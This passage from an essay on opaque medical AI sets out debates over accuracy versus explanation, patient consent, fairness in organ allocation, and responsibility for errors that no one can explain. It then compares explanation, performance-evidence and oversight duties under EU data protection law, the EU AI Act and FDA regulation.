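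Hatherley and colleagues predicted this kind of result. They object that London assumes accuracy leads directly to better health, when the benefit depends on how doctors and patients respond. If doctors ignore a black box but would use a slightly less accurate model that they understand, preferring the black box could lead to more deaths. This is possible, but none of these trials compared an opaque model with one that doctors could understand. The ECG trial that found fewer deaths does show that doctors sometimes act on an opaque model's warning and that patients can benefit.

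### Who is owed a reason?

Patients may want reasons even if nobody doubts a model's accuracy. Holm borrows an example from Bjerring and Busch, in which an opaque model ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her about the side effects and the model's accuracy, but not why the model ranks this operation above a smaller one. Holm concludes that testing can justify a doctor's belief in a model's output, but that a decision doctor and patient are supposed to make together requires more.

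Blackman and Veerapen reply that informed consent has never required an explanation of mechanisms. Doctors treat idiopathic illnesses, whose cause is unknown by definition, and reach some diagnoses only by ruling out everything else. Nobody argues that these patients cannot give informed consent.

The woman needs to know which outcome the network used to rank the operations, but not the network's weights. The developer could tell her this without explaining how the network makes its predictions. If the ranking was based on five-year survival, it left out what losing both breasts would mean to her, and she might accept a slightly higher risk to avoid that. Reliable survival estimates for each operation would help her more than a heat map, though producing them requires causal evidence about the treatments as well as accurate prediction.

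Reasons matter more when one person's gain is another's loss, as in the allocation of livers for transplant, which Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues discuss in *"Just" accuracy?* (2022). They agree with London that accurate predictions help to get the most benefit from scarce organs. But a fair procedure also needs public reasons and a way to appeal, and nobody can verify that an opaque score ignores improper considerations. Blackman and Veerapen object that critics often confuse opaque models with automated decisions, since a committee that uses a score can still give its own reasons. But if the score alone determines the order of the waiting list, the committee's only reason for passing over a patient is that someone else scored higher.

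The drug analogy helps little in such cases. A patient who takes lithium agrees to it for her own benefit, whereas a court can use a risk score against a defendant who never agreed to it. London's argument rests on accuracy, which is also harder to establish in court because a jailed defendant has no chance to show that the prediction was wrong. Rystrøm and colleagues note that administrative law in most democracies requires officials to give reasons for consequential decisions. The public may also see health care as different. Hatherley and colleagues cite a citizens' jury whose members were less likely to put interpretability above accuracy in health care than in other settings.

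### Who is responsible for an error nobody can explain?

Suppose an opaque model fails to flag a patient with sepsis, the patient dies, and nobody can say why the model failed. People normally blame someone for a harm only if that person could have foreseen and prevented it. The doctor could not see the fault, the developer did not foresee it, and the hospital relied on a good test result. Rystrøm and colleagues describe the same difficulty in government, where blame could fall on the official who used the output, the agency that adopted the system or the company that built it.

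When a model makes an error that no one can explain, some of the people involved may still be at fault. A hospital that never tested the model on its own patients is responsible for that omission, even if no one knows how the network produced the error. After the Tempe crash, investigators could criticise Uber's oversight of its operators without knowing why the car's software kept reclassifying the pedestrian.

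Even when everyone is careful, a good model misses some cases, so a single miss may fall within an error rate that the hospital knowingly accepted, much as surgeons accept a known rate of complications. But the miss may also come from a defect, such as a new laboratory code that the model misreads for every patient. The hospital should switch the model off if it has a defect, but may not need to change anything if the miss was an accepted risk. Staff who cannot explain the model's output can only tell which it was by comparing many cases, which takes time and may be impossible for a rare condition.

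Holm argues that doctors who must answer for a decision need to be able to judge the evidence behind it. Blackman and Veerapen quote one author who fears that a doctor whose diagnosis conflicts with a black box has no rational way to settle the disagreement, and others who fear that doctors will follow the model just to protect themselves. They also quote the opposing view that proven accuracy gives a doctor enough reason to act. Proven accuracy may excuse a doctor for following the model, but it does not help her recognise when the model is wrong. Hospitals and suppliers are better able to detect such errors, so they should bear most of the responsibility for them.

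### What the law requires

European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in a case against the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be.

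A company could give that kind of counterfactual explanation for a neural network, so the ruling does not ban black boxes. It also does not require evidence that a score is accurate. A company may still have to explain a score when a human is involved in the process, because the court had ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of many "high-risk" systems to achieve appropriate accuracy, give users enough information to interpret the output, and make it possible for a person to oversee the system and override it. Article 86 adds a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right covers listed uses, including credit scoring, predicting reoffending and emergency triage. It does not cover a system that counts as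 high-risk only because it is a medical device, so a patient whose cancer an image-reading network missed would generally have no claim under Article 86.

The Act's high-risk duties were originally to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

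In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mainly asks for evidence of performance. Grote notes that the FDA classes medical machine learning models as devices, like ultrasound and X-ray machines. For many devices, a company only has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which requires much less evidence than the trials London wants. The FDA does not generally require a model to explain each output or a doctor to review it. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images.

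Explanations matter in US law mainly because they can exempt software from FDA review. Since 2016, some software that advises health professionals has not counted as a medical device if the professionals can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption, but a readable risk score may, in which case its supplier does not have to show the FDA any evidence that it works. London and Ghassemi warn against substituting explanation for testing in this way.

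| | Explanation | Evidence of performance | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Yes, on request | Not under the 2025 ruling | Yes, a right to human intervention |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, for most listed uses | Yes | Yes |
| FDA, medical devices | Not in general | Yes, but often only equivalence | Not in general |
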